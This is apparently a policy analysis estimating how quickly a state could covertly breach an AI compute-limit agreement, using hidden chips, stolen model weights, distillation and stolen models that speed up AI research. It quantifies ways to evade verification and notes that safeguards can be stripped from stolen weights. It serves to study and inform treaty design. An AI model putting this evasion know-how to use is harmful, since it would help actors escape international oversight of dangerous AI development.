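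Staff are another constraint, because few people have the skills to advance general AI. A covert project would need to recruit some of them and explain their absence from ordinary work. It would also need compute beyond the main training run, because engineers usually try out methods on smaller models first and have to test and post-train the large one afterwards. If this work took half of the chips throughout, the times for fixed algorithms would double, and the 15 months in the last column would become about 21.

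These steps add to breakout time only if they come after the first breach. A state that expected an agreement could set chips aside, build a site and choose its staff before signing, when none of this was forbidden. In Plan A's estimates, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

### How many chips a cheat could hide

Plan A claims that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mainly because the chips are concentrated in large data centres that governments could declare. These data centres hold about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan. The planners would trace the rest through sales records.

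In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, roughly half of them in AI research and development. The remaining 1.5 per cent would therefore still be three million chips. The planners estimate with 80 per cent confidence that a competent Chinese effort could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world total without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate is about 1.5 million chips, which does not account for the chance that the United States finds the chips later. In the branch of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has about 500,000 chips, five times as many as in the running example.

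None of this has been tested, and present knowledge of the world's chips is much poorer. ChinaTalk commissioned two independent estimates of China's stock, one based on the supply of chips and one on the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders cannot see how many chips China smuggles or rents abroad. The 100,000 chips in the example are less than 4 per cent of that estimate, well within its margin of error. Smuggling alone could supply them. Grunewald and Fist, whose work appears in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Public information on large clusters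 is limited everywhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its dataset of more than 500 systems worldwide covers only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity.

Governments enforcing an agreement, though, would have sales records, auditors and intelligence agencies, while outside analysts have no power to inspect. The governments' count should therefore be far better than ChinaTalk's, but whether it would reach 98.5 per cent is a matter of judgement.

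A cheater might also train a model without moving its chips. A 10^27 FLOP training run takes about 790 million chip-hours at the speeds in the example. If China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, they provide about 24.5 billion chip-hours a year, and the run would use about 3 per cent of that total. Even if auditors could account for 95 per cent of the chips' time, the remaining hours would be enough for the run.

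### Why Plan A's planners expect a decade

500,000 chips would deliver 3 × 10^27 FLOP in less than seven months by the baseline formula, which assumes a team that already knows how to turn the computation into the forbidden model. The planners estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade. Their estimate is longer because it covers an intelligence explosion by a project that has to discover the method as it goes, which also takes chips for experiments.

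In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), a coauthor of *AI 2040*, gives the rule of thumb behind that view. The *AI 2040* team's best guess is that cutting research compute tenfold makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. Suppose a leading developer has 50 million chips, half of them used for research in the scenario, and would take 18 months, as in Gan's model, to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. If Larsen's factor held for cuts of any size, a project with all three million missing chips would take about 13 years, or seven at the low end of his range. A project with 500,000 would take about 54 years, or 18 at the low end.

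These calculations extrapolate Larsen's estimate well beyond the single tenfold cut it describes, and they ignore any help the project gets from published research. They do show that "more than a decade" follows fairly naturally from the planners' assumptions, and that a large project could finish in under ten years at the more cautious end of their range. Larsen writes that many people on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". He attributes most of the uncertainty in the slowdown factor to disagreement over how fast software is improving now.

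Breakout time also depends heavily on when governments sign. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, they sign in 2029, shortly before AI would have automated AI research. If they signed after that point, a covert project would start with far better tools, and the planners consider such a project much more worrying.

Some critics doubt that chips will remain the bottleneck. When the AI Futures Project announced the scenario, one reader objected that researchers who can still publish will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another reader thought small laboratories were unlikely to manage this, arguing that around 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Neither offered measurements. If the first reader is right, A in the formula could increase by orders of magnitude, and a limit on chips would lengthen breakout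 time very little.

### The best open-weight model as the starting point

A covert project that steals nothing would start from the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, rather than train one from scratch.

Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, and those models are close to the frontier. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. According to the September essay, open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by an estimated six to eight months. These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and the gap to models that companies keep for internal use may be larger.

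In the running example, a lag of this size saves a cheat some time, but not much. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and algorithms have improved about threefold a year, so effective compute has grown roughly twelvefold a year. At that rate, a model six and a half months behind the frontier has about a quarter of the frontier's effective compute. If the best permitted model took 10^27 FLOP, the best open-weight model would be worth about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly three months of the hidden cluster's work. Starting from it would cut the 13 months to about 10 and the 33 months to about 30, if the project could build on the downloaded model without wasting any of the earlier training.

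The starting point could improve further if companies keep releasing weights. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and said that it would release the weights. Moonshot itself did not place the model at the frontier, according to *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Some press coverage nevertheless claimed that the model had erased America's lead. Transformer expects Chinese companies to stop releasing their best weights fairly soon, because open models with advanced hacking abilities would endanger China as well. It cites a Reuters report that the Chinese government was considering restrictions.

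Even if developers stop releasing open-weight models, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. An agreement that destroyed every closed model above its limits would still leave a cheat able to start from the best open-weight model.

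## Stolen weights as a head start in effective compute

A cheat who steals the best permitted model starts further ahead than one who downloads an open-weight model. In the running example, the stolen model took 10^27 FLOP to train, which is 11 months of work for the hidden cluster. The theft saves all 11 months only if all of that training counts toward a stronger model. Even then, most of the work may remain if the forbidden level is far above the stolen model.

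### What the file contains and what it lacks

How much computation a thief saves depends on the model. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) converts an outside estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, into nearly 28 million hours on an H100. The paper assumes that each chip delivers 380 trillion useful operations a second, close to the 350 trillion in the running example. The hidden cluster could do that work in about 12 days, so stealing GPT-4o would save little time.

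The thief also benefits from work that the FLOP count leaves out. Engineers chose and cleaned the training text, built the practice tasks, and tried many methods on smaller models before the final run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most of the compute AI companies buy goes on experiments. Epoch AI could check this for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), because they published accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Both spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. The stolen model reflects whatever those experiments taught its developer, but the thief doesn't get the record of what failed or the plans for the next model.

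A thief who steals the weights still needs other things, most obviously chips. One copy of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills the memory of about 13 H100s, so the hidden cluster could easily run it. Serving customers on the scale of the leading companies would be much harder. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that if a model needs a lot of computation for each answer, running it widely would cost far more than the training the thief avoided.

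The file also lacks the training code, the data and the staff's knowledge. Engineers can read the size of the network and much of its design from the weights, but not how the developer trained it. Epoch AI describes two cases that suggest how long a good team needs to work out such things. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

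A few months of rebuilding would matter little to a project that still had years of computing ahead. For a thief already close to the forbidden level, rebuilding could take longer than the remaining computation. Published research would shorten the rebuilding under Plan A, and MIRI's ban on research would lengthen it.

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends an earlier scenario in which China steals both algorithmic secrets and finished weights but never quite catches up, because it has too few chips. In that scenario, China is chasing a leader that keeps improving. A covert project under a cap has an easier task because it only has to reach a fixed level before anyone stops it.

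### Subtracting the stolen model

The theft changes one term in the baseline formula:

T = (E − c × W) / (S × A)

W is the effective compute of the stolen model. The carry-over share, c, is the fraction of W that the thief would otherwise have had to use to reach the forbidden level. It is 1 if all of the stolen training counts toward that level and 0 if none of it does. E is still the effective compute needed to reach the forbidden level, and S × A is still the project's effective speed.

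The table shows this calculation for the hidden cluster and a stolen model of 10^27 FLOP, with the same nearby and distant forbidden levels as before (1.2 × 10^27 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP). "Improving" again means that algorithms improve threefold each year.

| Carry-over share | Nearby level, fixed algorithms | Nearby level, improving | Distant level, fixed algorithms | Distant level, improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
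| No theft | 13 months | 9 months | 33 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 6 months | 27 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 5 months | 4 months | 25 months | 13 months |
| 100% | 2 months | 2 months | 22 months | 12 months |

With fixed algorithms and full carry-over, the theft saves 11 months in both cases, which is five-sixths of the breakout time for the nearby level and a third for the distant one. If the forbidden level were ten times the stolen model's compute, at 10^28 FLOP, breakout would take 110 months without the theft and 99 with it.

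The difference grows if algorithms improve over time. The theft then saves about seven of the nine months needed to reach the nearby level but only three of the 15 needed for the distant one, because the thief has to do the remaining work early, before better algorithms are available.

So theft shortens breakout time most when the cap is close to the forbidden level. A cap far below that level protects against theft as well as against ordinary cheating, since a party that stole the model would still have to do most of the computation. Nobody can say which column describes a real agreement, though Plan A would move towards the case with the smaller gap as the parties raised their cap.

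A cheat who steals nothing can still start from the best open-weight model, which on the earlier estimate cuts the time to reach the nearby level to about 10 months and the distant one to about 30. Theft with full carry-over therefore adds about eight months to the head start anyone can get from an open-weight model. All the times in the table cover only the training run. If the project spent half its chips on experiments throughout, a two-month run would take more than four months.

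### Why a uranium stock works differently

Analysts know how much of the enrichment work for a bomb has already been done in a given uranium stock. At 60 per cent enrichment, it is 97 per cent. For the stolen model, the share depends on which capability level matters. The model contains 83 per cent of the work needed for the nearby level and 33 per cent of the work needed for the distant one, and the true level could be neither.

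The separation work already done on uranium also carries over automatically, because the same atoms go into the next cascade and only the work lost in the tails is wasted. A thief who wants a stronger model than the stolen one, however, may need a larger network, and would then have to find a way to transfer the old training into it.

A state uses up uranium when it builds a bomb. The 440.9 kg of 60 per cent material that Iran held before the 2025 strikes would make about ten bombs at 42 kg each. A stolen model can supply any number of projects, since training one copy does not change the others. But a second theft adds much less than a second batch of uranium, because two models trained with 10^27 FLOP each do not combine into one trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

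### How much of the training carries over

No developer seems to have published a carry-over share for a frontier model, so the evidence is indirect. The share depends on what the thief does next.

The easiest way to use stolen weights is to keep the network as it is and train it further. Developers do this themselves when they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Epoch AI gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the further training. That is almost the same as the estimate for GPT-4o alone. If the assumption is right, nearly all the earlier training carried over, and a small amount of additional compute produced a large improvement in reasoning. However, the estimate can't prove that the further training used little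 compute, because it assumes this.

American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A thief who takes a finished model also gets the results of that computation. Adding an equal amount of such training would take a large part of the original training compute.

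Chinese laboratories may already be building on weights they did not train, as a thief would. In AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, people describe DeepSeek's open releases as supplying a nearly frontier base model, which other companies train further to close the remaining gap. This account is second-hand and includes no measurements. DeepSeek also publishes papers on its methods, and a thief might not have such papers for a stolen model.

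Removing safeguards takes the least work of all. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, points out that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, and the same holds for stolen weights. Carry-over hardly matters here because the thief isn't trying to make the model more capable. Removing safeguards matters most under an agreement whose forbidden level includes help with biological or cyber attacks, because the permitted model might already be able to give that help without its safeguards. If so, breakout time would be close to zero.

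A network of fixed size gains less and less from more training, so developers usually build a larger one when they have much more compute. A thief aiming for a capability level far above the stolen model's would probably have to do the same. One method is to copy the stolen weights into a larger network, initialize the added weights and continue training. Engineers have done this with small models, but how much compute it would save at the frontier is not public.

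The other method is to train the larger network from scratch with the stolen model as its teacher. If the teacher lets the new network reach the stolen model's level with 1/g of the usual computation, the carry-over share is 1 − 1/g. A twofold saving gives a share of 50 per cent, a fourfold saving 75 per cent and a sixfold saving 83 per cent. Evidence on how much computation a teacher model saves is therefore directly relevant to the table.

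One experiment measured carry-over for damaged weights. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a way for a group to train and run a model together without any member holding a usable copy. Each member has only some of the layers, and mathematical transforms keep layers from different versions from fitting together. To test what a thief with all the pieces could do, the researchers took Llama 3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and a similar model they trained themselves. They joined mismatched layers and retrained the result on web text.

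At the start, the patched-together models predicted text about as badly as random numbers would. For one type of transform, retraining them took about 60 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch, so roughly 40 per cent of the original work survived. The researchers stress that 60 per cent is still too much computation for even a medium-sized group of thieves. A state could supply that much. In the running example, a surviving share of 40 per cent would cut the 13 months to about nine. But the experiment used models with about a billion weights, and it measured the computation needed to regain the original performance, not to exceed it.

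### Distillation as a partial substitute for theft

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, describes this as a cheap way to move abilities from large models to small ones with very little loss. Companies routinely distill their own models but object when a rival distills them without permission, often through thousands of false accounts.

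The most useful published figures come from DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students; MATH, another set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
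|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A model's "active weights" are those it uses for each word, which for R1 are a small fraction of the total. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the usual pre-training compute on GPQA and hundreds of times or more on MATH. This gap suggests that the student models learned some skills much more thoroughly than others. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens (the fragments of words that models process). Its developers combined distillation with other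 methods, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI's overall guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation makes training several times more efficient but doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

It needs surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Smaller experiments show that the gain from distillation depends heavily on the student model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on worked solutions from three commercial models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the student's score rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for a version trained only on questions and answers. On the harder MATH problems, its score rose from 1 per cent to between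 12 and 16 per cent, but training on questions and answers alone raised it to 11 per cent. A starting score below 1 per cent on school arithmetic probably means that the student often failed to answer in the expected form before training, which would inflate the apparent gain.

A stronger student model may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports the same kind of test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which initially scored 68.4 per cent on 500 MATH problems. After training on outputs from the larger Qwen3-14B, it scored 67.8 per cent, and its coding score fell from 94.5 to 91.5. When the researchers trained it on final answers without the reasoning, its MATH score fell to 31.4 per cent. Teacher and student came from the same family, which may have left the student little to learn. Each experiment also used a single chip for about 15 hours, far less than a serious campaign would.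 But a cheat who started from the best open-weight model would also have a strong student, and much of its training may already have come from American models, so another round of distillation could bring less than the averages suggest.

People in the industry disagree about how much distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that it has been oversold: a stronger model's outputs are an excellent way to start a model reasoning, but they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert finds that the gains are very uneven, and largest where a laboratory lacks its own full training process for a skill (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Interconnects). A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies that this was true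 until recently, and gives the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an exception (*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

There is more agreement that distillation doesn't take a student model far past its teacher. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that the method could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever overtake. *The Imitation Trap* also gives a second reason for the ban, avoiding trouble with Washington. In the head-start formula, then, distillation helps up to the level of the best permitted model, and the rest of the way to the forbidden level takes as much compute as before.

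### What theft adds to distillation

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half of the lead that American laboratories should get from their extra compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. 80,000 Hours describes the same benefit from distillation as equivalent to having four times as many chips. IFP calibrated its figure partly on the R1 students, as Epoch AI did, so the two estimates support each other less than they seem to.

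If distillation is worth a factor of four up to the teacher's level, the hidden cluster could match the best permitted model in about three months instead of 11. It would then need two more months to reach the nearby forbidden level, or 22 to reach the distant one, giving the totals of five and 25 months in the 75 per cent row of the table. Theft with full carry-over would take two and 22 months, only about three months less than distillation. If distillation were worth a factor of two, theft would save between five and six months more than distillation.

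That is less than most discussion of weight security implies, but the comparison overstates what distillation can do, partly by assuming that a student picks up all of the teacher's abilities. A thief has the whole model on the first day, whereas the R1 students learned some abilities far better than others. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to recall facts less well, and that a laboratory will probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents concluded that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip*).

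Distillation also depends on access, which developers can restrict. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and monitor for large-scale copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways round it. ChinaTalk thinks the measures work less well for programming, because a model's code and actions stay visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Programming is the skill that matters most for building better AI. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of 16 million Chinese exchanges with Claude in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, and it concentrated on coding. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to change the incentives.

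A company or an agreement could also keep the strongest models off the market. Outsiders could then not distill them, and a cheater would have to start from the best open-weight model, 10 months from the nearby level. Theft would save eight of those months. Weight security therefore matters more under an agreement that withholds the best models than under one that lets companies sell access to them.

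A stolen model is also a better teacher for distillation than a rented one, because the thief can see all its reasoning and query it without limit or detection. The thief can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which companies rarely show their customers in full. Alibaba's engineers found that this detail is useful when the teacher assesses the student's own attempts instead of only supplying examples. A Qwen3 student trained this way scored 74.4 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems, against 55.0 per cent for one that had only copied examples, and used about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed. Microsoft researchers have since made a version of the method work with a teacher they could only query from outside, so the thief's advantage here may not last.

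### Counting the head start in months

People usually measure a lead in AI in months, but the number of months a theft saves depends on the size of the thief's cluster. In the running example, the theft saves one particular cluster 11 months of work. A project with 500,000 chips, the size in the covert branch of Plan A, would need only about two months to do the same training, so the theft would save it far less time. The larger project would also reach the forbidden level sooner with or without the theft.

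The 13 months in IFP's estimate are months of progress at the frontier. At the growth rate used earlier, about twelvefold a year, effective compute grows 16-fold in a little over 13 months. The distant forbidden level, at three times the best permitted model, is about five months of frontier progress away at that rate. The hidden cluster would take 22 months to cover the same distance from the stolen model, even assuming full carry-over. Quoting five months as the breakout time would be a serious mistake, because that figure applies to companies with far more chips.

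Estimates of the American lead are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, China has lagged the US by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for American models not yet released. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter limits on chips and distillation could increase the lag to about nine months.

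All of these look backwards, measuring how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. Breakout time is how long a particular party would take to reach a given level from its current position. scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the forward-looking answer depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research. A follower that is seven months behind by the backward-looking measure could therefore take much longer than that to catch up, or less time if it can copy.

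Effective compute avoids some of this, because a stolen model represents the same number of FLOP whoever steals it. Its weak point is the threefold yearly rate used to convert between algorithms and chips, which may be wrong. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the rate could be far higher. One commenter on the post thinks threefold is too low for catching up with an existing model and calculates a rate of 16 to 26-fold a year from benchmark scores, but calls those figures overestimates. Estimates based only on pre-training are too low, because they leave out distillation and post-training.

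The value of a theft depends heavily on which estimate is right. A cheat who waited a year and then matched the stolen model from scratch would need nearly four months of the hidden cluster's time at the threefold rate, and about three weeks at the 16-fold rate. At the faster rate, stealing a year-old model would save very little time, provided that algorithms keep improving and the cheat can obtain the improvements.

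## Stolen models that can do AI research

Stealing a model gives the thief a head start that saves a fixed amount of work. If the model can do AI research, it also speeds up the remaining work, because the thief can run many copies of it to look for better algorithms. This speedup saves the most time for a thief with a lot of work left, for whom the head start alone removes the smallest share of the work.

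### The research multiplier

The research multiplier is how many times faster AI research goes with a given model's help than without it. Suppose a covert project has stolen a model and would need another 12 months to reach the forbidden level if its people did all the research themselves. A constant multiplier of 2 would cut that to six months, and a constant multiplier of 4 would cut it to three.

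The multiplier would probably not stay constant, since the project would use its discoveries to train a better model, which would then speed up the research further. If M(x) is the multiplier once the project has covered a fraction x of the path, and T₀ is the unaided time, then

T = T₀ × ∫₀¹ dx / M(x)

Suppose the multiplier rises exponentially from 1 at the start to 10 at the end, so that M(x) = 10^x. The integral is then (1 − 1/10) / ln 10, or about 0.39, and the 12 months shrink to about 4.7. A multiplier of 10 from the first day would leave only 1.2 months. The rising multiplier saves less time because the project covers the early part of the path at close to human speed, and the first half takes about 3.6 of the 4.7 months.

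The starting multiplier therefore matters a great deal. If the stolen model doubled the project's pace on the first day and the multiplier then rose to 10, the project would take three months. That is only slightly longer than the 2.6 months it would take if the multiplier rose from 1 to 100. A thief who steals a strong research model skips the slow early period that its developer had to work through.

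The word "multiplier" can mislead because people apply it to coding, to algorithms and to overall progress. An engineer who writes code four times faster still has to wait for experiments, so algorithms improve less than four times faster. Models also improve through extra training compute, so a speedup in algorithms overstates the speedup in models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an earlier fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, applies its multiplier only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that algorithms account for about half of past progress, so a fourfold speedup in algorithms roughly doubles the overall pace. The exact figure is 2.5 times for a company that keeps adding chips and 2 times for a covert project whose stock of chips doesn't grow.

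### Copies, chips and experiments

To speed up its research with a stolen model, the project first sets aside some chips to run it. Dividing the number of those chips by the number each copy needs gives the number of copies. How much research labour each copy adds depends on how fast and how well it works. That labour produces better algorithms only if the project also has compute for testing ideas.

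In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a company uses 6 per cent of its compute to run 200,000 copies of a model at 30 times human thinking speed. The company has about four million H100-equivalents around that time, so each copy takes a little more than one chip. At that ratio, half of the hidden cluster in the running example could run about 40,000 copies. A real model might need many more chips per copy. Even 4,000 copies would be a large workforce, though, since Scher and colleagues put the number of people worldwide who can advance general AI in the thousands or tens of thousands.

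Staff would be much less of a constraint for a thief whose stolen model could do AI research. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a thief with the right AI software could build stronger systems without first assembling a talented workforce. A project with fewer people also has fewer who might talk to a foreign intelligence service.

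The limited supply of chips works against this, because the copies, the experiments and the main training run must share the hidden cluster's 100,000 chips. Experiments can take up most of the computing power used for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

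How much the extra copies help depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard result in economics that if a company spends its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1 per cent. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. The table therefore gives labour a weight of one-third and experimental compute a weight of two-thirds, and assumes that the copies provide 100 times as much labour as the project's human staff. Its rows show the resulting research multiplier using a weighted arithmetic, geometric and harmonic mean of the two inputs.

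| How labour and experiments combine | Experiments unchanged | Copies take half the compute for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Labour can fully replace experiments | 34 | 34 |
| Each can partly replace the other | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Each depends heavily on the other | 1.5 | 0.75 |

In the bottom row, no number of copies could raise the multiplier above 1.5, and a project that gave them half of its experimental compute would progress more slowly than it would with no copies. A sensible project would run far fewer. All the inputs are illustrative, but depending on their values, the same stolen model on the same chips could speed a project up thirtyfold or slow it down.

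### The dispute over how far compute limits automated research

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The economists Whitfill and Wu tried to work it out from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive, partly because the data are poor and partly because it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. They would like laboratories to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

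The evidence that compute does limit progress is especially unfavourable to a covert project. Gundlach and colleagues, also summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Many of the improvements therefore help only developers with a lot of compute. In the most extreme case, better algorithms raise a model's capability until they need more compute than is available, and then stop helping. A project with a fixed cluster would reach that limit however many copies of the stolen model it ran.

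The same data may also reflect companies' incentives. They have been adding chips for years, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for methods that suit small clusters. A covert project would have the opposite incentive. The key question is whether good small-scale methods exist. Past progress can't settle it because few people have looked hard for them.

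Cunningham and colleagues list other factors that could slow progress. Copies may quickly use up the easy improvements. Progress may depend on better training data, which AI can only partly supply. Models may also become very good at tasks with checkable answers, such as making code run faster, without developing the judgement to find a new approach. Progress would then be fast in the parts of AI development that AI handles well and slow in the rest.

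Even forecasters who expect a very fast takeoff allow for a large bottleneck. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of an AI model match 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed, yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to diminishing returns to programming and to bottlenecks elsewhere, and call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess.

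Forecasts also differ widely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask when faster research would sustain itself with no growth in human labour or training compute. That is close to the position of a covert project with a fixed cluster. In their model, acceleration sustains itself when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

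- how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year;
- how much research effort rises with each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks;
- how many ECI points models gain when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5.

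For the feedback to sustain itself, each ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent a point over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger.

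*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar test, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. In the paper's model, a developer can pass the critical point before any acceleration is visible, and can also progress rapidly without passing it. Governments watching the pace of progress could therefore misjudge what a thief could do with a stolen model.

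A stolen model can speed up a thief's research without self-sustaining acceleration. A constant multiplier of 2 halves the remaining research time. Feedback determines whether the multiplier keeps rising as the research progresses, as in the exponential example, or stays near its initial value.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

Most of the evidence on how much AI research models can do comes from the companies that build them. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from below 1 per cent in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and rated them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the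 work from general instructions and people only supervise. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Copies of Claude both studied and rated the tasks, so the figure relies on Claude's assessment of its own work as well as on Anthropic's reporting.

The index also measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. A model could lead a quarter of the tasks and barely shorten the schedule if the remaining tasks determine how long the work takes.

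OpenAI's evidence is similar. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, which Cunningham and colleagues take as a sign that such work has become much more valuable. In September it claimed, based on its own measurements, to have an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks worth a few days of a skilled person's time under human direction. It is aiming for a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

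Staff surveys give the largest estimates but deserve the least weight. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and how the questions were framed, and its own earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

The best outside evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's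 version of the ECI, the speedup since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

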